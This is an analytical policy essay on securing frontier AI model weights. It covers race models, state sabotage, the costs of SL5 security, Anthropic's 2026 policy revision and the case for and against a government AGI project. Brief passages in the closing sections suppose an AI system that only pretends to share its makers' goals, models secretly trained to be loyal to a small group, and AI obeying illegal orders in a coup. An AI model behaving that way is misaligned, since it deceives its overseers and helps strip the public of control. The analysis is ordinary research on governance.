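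### What formal race models imply

Formal models of technology races help show which effect is likely to be stronger. The models described here don't include weight theft, so applying them to it requires considering how theft would change their inputs.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, when another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

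Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when:

s = Δ/e

This is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to reduce its own safety and overtake it. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

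The formula covers both main arguments. Secure weights preserve Δ, which allows more safety, but they may also raise e, because losing to a rival is worse when you can't steal its model.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are easy to steal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Secure weights, slightly higher stakes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Secure weights, much higher stakes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% |

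*Illustrative values in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public information.*

In the table, security doubles the lead, so it reduces the danger as long as enmity less than doubles. Nobody has good evidence about how much security changes either one. At Jordan's extreme of no security, both Δ and e approach zero and the formula gives no clear result, which is another reason not to rely on that extreme. In this model, teams that take the same precautions are equally dangerous, so the result doesn't depend on a safety gap.

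The model gives less support to habryka's point about information. With two teams, maximum enmity, and capabilities spread over the same range as safety levels, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and about 67% if both teams know both. The risk rises because teams that learn they are close in capability cut corners on safety to get ahead.

However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information can also help. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon safety to win. Overall, public information is less risky than each state knowing only its own capability, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage makes winning much more likely. A race to start an intelligence explosion might be highly decisive, which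 would make habryka's argument weakest when the stakes are highest.

In another model, a larger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper, models two states deciding whether to deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is only moderate, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. But if hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

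Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level near the finish may not want to risk cheating, and those far behind have given up, but a runner who is slightly behind may think cheating is the only way to win. In the model, each state's knowledge can grow from period to period, and a state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful technology more safely. Both states also prefer losing to a shared disaster, but real leaders may not if they think losing would end their country.

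In the model of the race, catching up means understanding the technology better, so theft by a hostile, capable country could reduce the risk only if it brought that understanding. A thief gets the AI's capabilities without the developer's records of its faults, so it may have a more powerful system to take risks with and no better idea of what those risks are. The safety gap does matter here. If a thief could quickly learn to run the AI as safely as its developer, theft would be closer to the kind of catching up that eases the race.

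The same authors briefly consider a world in which great powers can't keep secrets from each other. Two bitter rivals with equal knowledge should then take less risk than if one were behind. But openness also brings in states that would otherwise be too weak to compete, and a state with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it before it disappears. This last point weakens the claim that easy theft removes the incentive to sprint.

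A protected lead may also help in negotiations. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a leader offers to share some of its technical discoveries if its rival agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact can work only if the gap in knowledge falls within a certain range. A rival that can steal the discoveries has much less reason to sign, so good security may help make sharing possible.

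### Sabotage as a response to a secure lead

The country behind could try to wreck the leader's project instead of racing or stealing, the only responses considered so far. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government would see a rival close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival could endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and dominate everyone else if it kept control. They expect governments to respond with sabotage, and call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

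The sabotage could start quietly, with spies bribing or blackmailing employees to tamper with the model or its training data, and hackers making training fail in ways that look like ordinary bugs. If that didn't work, the government could hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

If they are right, a lead is worth less than the lead-time argument assumes. X may count on 17 months before Y catches up, but Y could attack before then. X might even hurry to finish before Y attacks, which would use up the time security was supposed to provide.

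They therefore consider trying to protect data centres completely impractical and destabilising. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other, and suggest similar understandings about fortified data centres. They want model weights to be secure enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, roughly SL3, and reject the goal of stopping a superpower.

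*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that this standoff would require security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage each other. It also questions how long such a balance would last. Training a frontier model now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. If it took far fewer, a country could no longer be sure of noticing a rival's project in time.

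SL5 protects weights from being copied, but a government can sabotage an AI project without copying them. No security level would stop a missile attack on the power station that supplies it. But an isolated network and carefully vetted staff would make covert sabotage much harder, because hackers and bribed employees need the same access to corrupt a model as to steal it. A government that still wanted to stop the project would have to use more violent methods or let it continue. Extreme security could therefore make sabotage less frequent but more dangerous.

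It is unclear how likely a government is to take that step. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though the people considering them thought the danger was enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest example of actual sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran couldn't retaliate as China or the United States could. It is also hard to say when a project would be close enough to dominance to justify an attack, particularly if most of its chips were serving ordinary customers.

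Inspections could make an attack less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day examine a data centre's code and report only whether it was training a forbidden model. This would let a developer keep its weights secure while reassuring its rivals, but the idea remains speculative.

A smaller safety gap does little by itself to change a rival's reasons for sabotage, because the rival is worried about what the leader will do and r_T hardly matters to it. The reason the gap is small matters more. If the leader is nearly as reckless as the thief, rivals have more reason to attack, and delaying the leader's project might make everyone safer. If instead the thief is careful, the leader may pose no more danger of an accident than before, but its rivals will still fear the power it could have over them.

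## What extreme security costs

Extreme security burdens a developer long before any spy tests it. It costs money, but most of the burden probably comes from making work slower and more secretive. Nobody has measured those effects.

| Cost | How it arises | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money and hardware | Shielded buildings, new chips, rewritten software | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites, a rough guess |
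| Slower research | Approvals, code checks, limited access to models | None; 10% and 50% appear only as illustrations |
| Restricted deployment | The protected network has no outside connection | None |
| Loss of foreign staff | Non-citizens generally can't get security clearances | None |
| Fewer people to check the work | Secrecy within the company and towards outsiders | None |

### Money and hardware

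The one published estimate is in a proposal for the American think tank IFP, written by the same people as RAND's report on model weights. The proposal estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would take "tens of billions in funding", but doesn't break this down or say how many sites it would buy.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows where some of the money would go. Buildings would have to meet much of the specification that American intelligence agencies use for their most secret rooms, including shielding against stray radio signals. Chips would have to protect the weights even from someone who controls the surrounding computer or physically attacks the hardware, which current chips can't fully do. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a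 developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

Securing software also takes a lot of work. For SL5, RAND wants developers to write their own software or get it from extremely reliable suppliers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that researchers at a frontier company use a long list of outside tools, many of them maintained by independent programmers. Replacing these tools takes engineers away from other work and may introduce new weaknesses, because fewer people have used the replacements and found their flaws.

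Spending more money may not speed up preparation for SL5 much. AI Lab Watch suggests that preparing in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive, though this is based only on its author's impressions from conversations with security specialists. The proposal for IFP would therefore have the United States develop the tools early and decide later whether to use them. It argues that this preparation wouldn't slow AI progress. If that is right, much of the money would be spent before any slowdown, which would begin when a developer turned the protection on.

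### Slower research

Brundage argues that a company can't accept a security measure that slows its research or product development by "say, 50%" when its closest competitor is only a few months behind. The 50% is illustrative, and he adds that most individual measures slow work much less. Aschenbrenner's example of American research running at 90% of its speed is also illustrative. AI Lab Watch considers the slowdown the main drawback of SL5 but has no figure for it either.

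The draft standard would slow developers in several ways. They must test and sign all code before it runs near the weights, and keep outside data in an isolated area until software and people have checked it. Two people must approve critical operations on the protected models. Large amounts of data can move between weight enclaves only on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but they regard this as an open problem.

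Secrecy slows research in other ways. If staff can discuss their work with only a few colleagues, fewer people will notice a mistake or suggest a better method. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that teams would see fewer of each other's results and that staff would enjoy their work less if security rules kept interrupting it.

Its author, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, suspects that safety research would suffer more than capabilities research. Most safety researchers currently experiment on the most capable model available, so they need wide access to it. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, may also require exporting data that reveals too much about the weights.

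It is plausible that extreme security would slow safety research more than capabilities research, but the evidence is thin. The draft standard puts interpretability work inside the weight enclaves, where the rules are strictest, but it puts training there too, so capabilities researchers would face many of the same obstacles. If safety research does slow down more, extreme security could raise the developer's own probability of catastrophe, r_D. The author still considers the slowdown a small sacrifice for a company that builds something so dangerous.

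### Fewer customers, staff and critics

SL5 would make it hard to sell access to the protected model, because the draft standard's isolated network rules out keeping the model available online. RAND assumed in 2024 that companies would need to keep frontier models online. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that adopted SL5 before reaching that point would lose revenue, but it could limit the loss by continuing to sell access to less capable models, since the draft lets each organisation decide which models need SL5 protection.

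Brundage thinks requiring a security clearance from everyone at a frontier American company would be unworkable because so many essential staff aren't citizens. Losing them could destroy the lead that security is supposed to protect. Others might find the rules annoying and leave, perhaps for a competitor or another country.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private alternative to government clearances, with five levels of vetting. The lowest involves baseline checks, while the highest two include interviews with the employee and their references. The researchers aren't sure this vetting is good enough. If it is, a company could keep most of its foreign staff, but a company that had to use government clearances might have to exclude many foreigners from the most sensitive work.

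Extreme security also makes it harder to notice when a developer is being careless. Anthropic, for example, promises to share unredacted risk reports on its models with ordinary staff, so that many employees can object if the public version leaves out something important. That check would weaken if only a small vetted group knew what a model could do. Outside reviewers might need an escort or a clearance, and the company would have more reasons to withhold evidence from the public.

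### Protecting the weights and little else

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts that companies can't afford to protect everything from the best state hackers. They also have product plans, customer data, code and algorithmic ideas to protect, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. He proposes concentrating the strongest protection on the weights of the few models that most need it.

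This may be practical because few people need to copy the weights. Even researchers at AI companies can usually do their work by sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. A company can therefore let small amounts of text in and out while blocking anything as large as the weights. RAND similarly noted in 2024 that most uses don't require "flexible read access" to the full weights.

Brundage imagines a data centre that weights can't leave without several people's approval. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, perhaps up to a daily limit. Several people would watch anyone who went near the chips and would understand exactly what that person was doing. A developer could add more precautions for a more sensitive model and accept the inconvenience.

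He compares weights to the secret keys that underpin secure websites and online payments. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their holders routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. The comparison shows that something can be both useful and well guarded, but model weights are harder to protect because a popular model runs constantly on thousands of chips, while the most valuable keys can stay offline most of the time.

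Brundage also admits that the technology for keeping data encrypted on a chip doesn't yet work for the largest models. He hopes that shared research, perhaps with government support, will make such tools cheaper. He cites single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services, as a security measure that also made work easier.

Protecting only the weights should avoid much of the secrecy between colleagues and spare more staff the strictest vetting. It could also make buildings cheaper, because the draft standard's requirements for them depend on whether a developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of ideas. But nobody has estimated the saving. A state that can't steal the weights may still steal the ideas and train its own model. Brundage replies that ideas are only useful to someone with computing hardware, but that argument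 applies better to terrorists than to China.

### Karnofsky's case against slowing down alone

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the latest rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect a sufficiently dangerous model well enough. He is not a neutral judge of this promise, because his wife co-founded the company and he has a large financial stake in it.

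In February 2026, Karnofsky explained why he wanted to change the policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company's models would become capable enough that the old policy, as most people understood it, would require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equivalent, such as deploying models only in very limited settings.

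Karnofsky thought Anthropic shouldn't do this alone. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he had said that many AI companies want to race and aren't waiting for somebody else to slow down first. He expected them to welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would give them a better chance to win and to recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

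A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act, but Karnofsky doubts that it would. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model added little risk of chemical or biological attacks. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in those circumstances would look alarmist, though he doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in others.

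Karnofsky also thinks the old policy encouraged wishful thinking. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He felt that pressure himself, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it.

His estimate of how long it would take to build security that can withstand state attackers is consistent with the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. His prediction of how competitors would react to a pause is harder to check. He may know them well, but he also works for a company that would lose a great deal by pausing.

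### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security at roughly SL4 is now only an industry-wide recommendation. It applies to models that could help expert teams create biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and to models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The policy doesn't recommend SL5 at either threshold.

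Anthropic promises that, even acting alone, it will keep its protections at least as strong as they already are and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would still delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible for one company. It cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but Anthropic also stopped promising protection at about SL4. The cost of acting alone better explains that decision.

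Other companies had already allowed themselves similar flexibility. AI Lab Watch quotes an OpenAI rule that lets the company lower its safeguards, subject to several conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its own recommendations may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's earlier policy also contained an escape clause.

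Williams and Freund assess the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The old policy set strict protections by default and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors did less. The new one sets weaker protections by default and strengthens them if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to think that admitting to the weaker default was better than keeping a promise the company probably wouldn't have honoured. They also value the new risk reports, which explain Anthropic's decisions to go ahead with models, and note that the company didn't weaken any protection already in place.

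They still have several objections. Without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Some people trust the company less because it let them believe the promise was binding. Eleven other companies have published similar policies, and some may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. And if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

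The last objection is hard for Anthropic to answer, because its reason for not acting alone is also a reason to seek rules that bind everyone. A voluntary agreement would be hard to enforce. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily prove how good its security is, so each will suspect the others of doing less than they promised.

AI Lab Watch had also asked companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they didn't have to compete. Anthropic's new recommendations come close to doing this. But they set the standard at SL4, and AI Lab Watch considers anything from SL3 to SL4 very inadequate for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

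### Whether weights are the right priority

Karnofsky has also become less sure that companies should put so much effort into protecting weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines ten companies with equally capable models. If three make their weights impossible to steal, a state can steal from one of the other seven, so the world is hardly safer until all ten are secure.

The earlier example with three developers supports his argument, but the argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because no one else has an equivalent model.

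Protection against sabotage is different, because each company that achieves it helps even if others fail. If attackers had tampered with the models of seven of ten companies, the world would still have three trustworthy sources of AI. Karnofsky has therefore considered shifting the emphasis from keeping models secret to preventing tampering, though many of the same measures do both.

In February 2026, he added that focusing on weights may have led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. The company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks that was reasonable but worries that this work took attention from many small improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. He still considers protecting weights extremely important.

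### When being overtaken matters more than theft

The argument against a developer slowing down alone also depends on its competitors being less safe. Anthropic warns that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If those developers were as careful as Anthropic, being overtaken would hurt its business but would not increase the risk of catastrophe.

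The policy also implies that developers need less protection against a thief that Anthropic has good reason to consider safe. Under its industry-wide recommendations, developers would protect their weights against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats.

In the who-leads case, we can compare the two effects directly. Extreme security reduces the probability of theft by d, and a theft would raise the thief's chance of leading by s, so security lowers the thief's chance of leading by ds. But suppose it also slows the developer down and raises a rival's chance of leading by k. If the rival is as dangerous as the thief, the net reduction in risk is:

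(ds − k)(r_T − r_D)

Suppose security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 10%, so that d is 0.5, and s is 0.3. Then ds is 0.15. With r_D at 5%, these are the results for a reckless thief (r_T of 20%), an equally careful one (5%) and a more careful one (2%):

| Rise in the rival's chance of leading (k) | Reckless | Equally careful | More careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.25 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.15 |
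| 0.2 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.15 |

*Net reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Illustrative values; a negative number means that security increases the risk.*

A wider safety gap makes both theft and being overtaken worse, so it doesn't determine whether security is worthwhile. When the thief and the rival are more dangerous than the developer, security helps only if ds is larger than k. Someone who thinks foreign laboratories are reckless could therefore reasonably support or oppose extreme security, depending on how much they expect it to slow the developer down.

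The step from SL4 to SL5 alone is harder to justify. With d at 0.2, as in the earlier examples, ds is only 0.06. The added security then increases the risk if it raises a reckless rival's chance of leading by more than six percentage points.

The company that overtakes the developer may not resemble the thief, though. If Anthropic slowed down, another American company might take the lead, while the main concern about theft is China. Suppose the American rival has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, the thief has a 20% chance, and k is 0.2. Being overtaken adds only 0.4 percentage points to the risk, and security still reduces the risk by 1.85 points. If instead the thief is as careful as the developer and the American rival has the 20% chance, security prevents no risk from theft and adds three points. So anyone who uses Anthropic's argument needs to say who would overtake the developer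 and how careful they would be.

In the added-holder case, it matters less whether the developer is overtaken, because every holder adds risk regardless of who is ahead. With d at 0.5 and independent failures, security against an equally careful thief reduces risk by about 2.4 percentage points. The main danger in this case is that security slows safety research and so makes the developer less safe. Security would stop being worthwhile if that slowdown raised r_D from 5% to more than about 7.4%.

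A company that secures its weights alone may also get less protection than it expects. If it slows down and a less secure competitor takes the lead, the thief will want the competitor's model instead. An agreement among American developers to improve security would make d larger and k smaller, because a thief would have fewer easy targets and no American company would gain by staying insecure. The American developers could still lose their lead to a foreign developer that hadn't joined.

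## The case for government-secured AI projects

If a company can't manage extreme security alone, a government could provide it. Advocates of government-secured projects also want frontier development to move under a state's control, because they think only a state can protect weights from other states. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

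### From government help to government control

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary, because a private company probably can't defend itself once its weights become the top target of China's state security ministry. Its researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and they would have to work in a sealed facility and accept limits on leaving. The data centres would need physical protection that only a government can supply.

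He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, rather than being literally nationalised. The government would deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a stronger version, in which the government directly controls a single project. The president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the supply of scarce materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could take most of the available computing power, which would in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model. She notes that lawyers might well challenge this, especially if Congress or the courts hadn't approved it.

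*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from a similar fear. It claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. That could be true even though nobody has confirmed a theft of weights, since a spy on the staff may not have reached them. But the paper, which followed a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, warns that doing so wouldn't be easy.

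The weak point in the security argument is the step from needing government help to needing government control. RAND judged in 2024 that a company would probably need the national security community's help to reach SL5. But a government can vet a company's staff, warn it about attackers and guard its buildings without deciding which models it trains. To justify government control, Aschenbrenner therefore needs his other arguments, which have little to do with theft. He doesn't want a chief executive to command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and he expects commercial competition to push companies through an intelligence explosion too fast.

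He also relies openly on a safety gap. He writes that private laboratories' precautions won't matter because after the theft "we'll be at the mercy of the CCP's and North Korea's safety precautions" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). This is true only if the thief takes the lead. In the added-holder case, the laboratory's own copy remains dangerous. Even with a reckless thief (r_T of 20%), a laboratory that reduces its r_D from 5% to 2.5% still cuts the total risk from 24% to 22%.

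### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Let r_P be the probability that the state project itself causes a catastrophe, while r_D still refers to a private developer.

| Comparison | What it settles |
|---|---|
| State project and foreign thief (r_P and r_T) | How much a change of leader would matter |
| State project and private laboratory (r_P and r_D) | Whether moving the model makes the original copy safer |
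| One holder and several | How many organisations could each cause a catastrophe |

Someone who thinks Chinese agencies are reckless has a reason to prevent theft, but not necessarily a reason to think the Pentagon would run a model more safely than Anthropic does. Neither belief shows that one American project is better than three.

Some illustrative numbers show how much each comparison matters. Suppose a private laboratory has an r_D of 5% and a 30% chance of losing its weights, and a state project would cut that chance to 10%. The table gives the highest r_P at which the project would still reduce total risk.

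| Thief | Replaces one laboratory, added holder | Replaces one laboratory, who leads | Replaces three laboratories, added holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless (r_T = 20%) | 8.9% | 5.9% | 24.0% |
| Equally careful (5%) | 6.0% | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| More careful (2%) | 5.4% | 4.8% | 15.2% |

*Failures are independent in the added-holder columns. In the who-leads column, s is 0.3 and the thief can't lead without stealing.*

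If thieves are much less safe than laboratories, a state project that replaces one laboratory can be almost four percentage points more dangerous than that laboratory and still be worthwhile. If they are equally safe, this margin shrinks to one point in the added-holder case and to zero in the who-leads case. If the thief is safer than the laboratory, the state must also be safer than the laboratory to break even in the who-leads case. So the smaller the safety gap between thieves and laboratories, the more the argument depends on the state being a careful developer, and no state has yet built a frontier model that could show whether it is.

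The figures for three laboratories are much higher, mostly because each laboratory could cause a catastrophe itself. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% even if nobody steals anything. Merging the laboratories, whether into a government project or a private company, would remove most of that risk, provided the merged project is no more dangerous than each of them was.

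This benefit also depends on the laboratories failing independently. If their methods are so similar that they would all fail together or not at all, the threshold with an equally careful thief falls from 16.7% to 7.7%.

### Whether one project is harder to steal from

The fall in the chance of theft from 30% to 10% is an assumption. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give reasons to doubt it in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They use "centralisation" to mean that a single Western organisation does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows.

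They agree that, other things being equal, one project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any single company and access to the government's best protection.

But a national project might provoke stronger attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. In the online discussion of the note, the authors gave the example of a project with 1,000 employees replacing three laboratories with 100 each. A reader objected that the comparison should hold total resources fixed, in which case one project would have fewer sets of software to check. That is right for a simple merger, but a government that centralises to beat China would probably also hire more people.

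Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly capable and would have the strongest motive. If so, centralisation would help least against the threat that is meant to justify it. SL3 or SL4 security should already stop most other thieves.

The sharpest reply was to their reasoning about China's motive. One reader argued that they were comparing a project with weaker companies at the same point in time, when the danger depends on how capable the model is. On this view, China gains as much by stealing a model of a given capability from a company as from a state, and the state's security is better, so centralisation should reduce theft. If centralisation also speeds up progress, that effect should be counted separately.

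The authors answered that the motive might be stronger even at the same level of capability. If the American government puts everything into one project, China may conclude that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States intends to dominate. The reader found this plausible but said it wasn't an incentive in the ordinary sense, because the model would be worth no more. The authors changed the word to "motivation".

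Another reader pointed out that making theft harder should discourage China as well as everyone else. The authors agreed, but thought the effect on China would be smaller because its spies are more skilled, and that a more intense race might cancel it out.

The first reader's method seems better because it doesn't attribute the appeal of a stronger model to centralisation. The signal to China could still matter, but probably less than in 2024, because a Chinese security minister has since written publicly about what Claude and GPT can do for hackers. Beijing therefore needs less convincing that frontier models are worth having.

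In the earlier example, three companies at SL5 each face a 10% chance of theft, which gives the thief a 27% chance of getting at least one model. One project with the same protection starts at 10%, so the extra attacks it provokes would have to almost triple its chance of being robbed before the three companies became the safer choice. If the alternative is three companies at SL4, with a combined chance of 66%, provocation is very unlikely to outweigh the benefit of a single SL5 project. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, but a spy agency that needs only one model might be able to rob all three companies through a flaw in equipment they all use.

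An earlier attack isn't always worse. Another participant noted that a model stolen before it can do much harm or automate AI research is a smaller loss. The authors replied that they weren't confident strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without centralisation.

### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson think it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess that it would be bad, mainly because it could concentrate power.

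With several projects, rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would work closely with a government headed by one president, and fewer outsiders could notice if somebody trained the models to be secretly loyal to a small group. This would make a coup easier and could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

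Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might do only pre-training and safety testing, while many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. But the authors doubt that a project would respect such limits once it had enormous power, because a government could drop them. A company, by contrast, loses customers to its rivals if it stops selling its best systems. The design also weakens security if the companies receive copies of the weights, because each copy gives a thief another target. Letting the companies adapt the models on the project's own computers would avoid that.

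Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by a private company. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. Special arrangements for governing AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time they were tested. This is a good argument against leaving such power to a chief executive. It is a weaker argument for a single project, because courts and laws can also restrain several companies, and because AI systems that obey illegal orders could have replaced the officers who might refuse them.

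None of this depends on the safety gap, so Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to centralisation would be just as strong if every thief were reckless. But preventing theft would then bring greater benefits to weigh against that objection.

Several readers thought the authors gave too little weight to opposing considerations. One observed that their conclusion depends on a low probability of AI takeover, since it hardly matters which humans would have held power if AI takes over. The authors put the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and concede that they haven't modelled the trade-off. A higher estimate would favour fewer projects if each project carries a separate risk.

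Another reader made that argument, comparing each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous, so that more projects mean more chances of disaster. The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that one misaligned system is less dangerous in a world with powerful aligned ones. A single responsible laboratory might also find a solution and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades the others to be careful. The urn comparison works better for a catastrophe that nobody can stop once it starts, such as an engineered pandemic, while the authors' reply works better for dangers that other AI systems can help contain.

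A different worry is that the sitting president would appoint somebody careless to run the project. This concerns r_P directly, and no organisational structure can rule it out.

The paper also argues that a national project would probably make the race with China worse, because China would probably centralise and speed up in response. Slowing down at the critical moment might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a longer lead. One reader disagreed, arguing that a single project could stop to investigate a warning sign more easily than several competing companies could. Both could be right, since a project with no domestic rivals could pause more easily but, given its purpose, be less willing to.

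Aschenbrenner would say the debate doesn't matter because a government project is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, arguing that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that two projects can still make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government can also get deeply involved through defence contracts without merging the developers' projects.

### Secrecy and military aims

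A state project might be more dangerous than a company because it would be more secret. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, argues against secrecy. He is writing about companies that keep the White House informed, but most of his reasoning applies at least as well to a government project.

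Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects that delay to grow when AI systems start to automate research, because leaders will fear a public backlash and faster competitors. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

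That group would face questions such as whether a system is only pretending to share its makers' goals, or whether to rebuild it in a less powerful form that people can monitor. The White House would hesitate to consult outsiders, since each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned, partly because they have reasons to want to believe it.

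Secrecy is also less effective than it appears. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project was successfully hidden from Congress, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. This counts against Aschenbrenner's premise that a state can keep its secrets from other states. But the Soviet spies took designs and ideas, which are easier to carry out of a laboratory than terabytes of weights.

His proposal shows that a project can secure its weights without being secret. He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, explain why they consider those models safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. Terrorists still wouldn't get the weights. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the safety case. Those figures are guesses. It is also hard to give 10,000 people remote access to a model on a fully isolated network.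 A government could still publish test results and its safety case while keeping the model isolated.

One participant in the discussion worried that openness would help other American companies, which are less capable spies than the Soviet Union was, and would also help developers of open models. A single national project would mostly remove the concern about American rivals, so it could be more open about safety than a company can, though officials might not choose to be.

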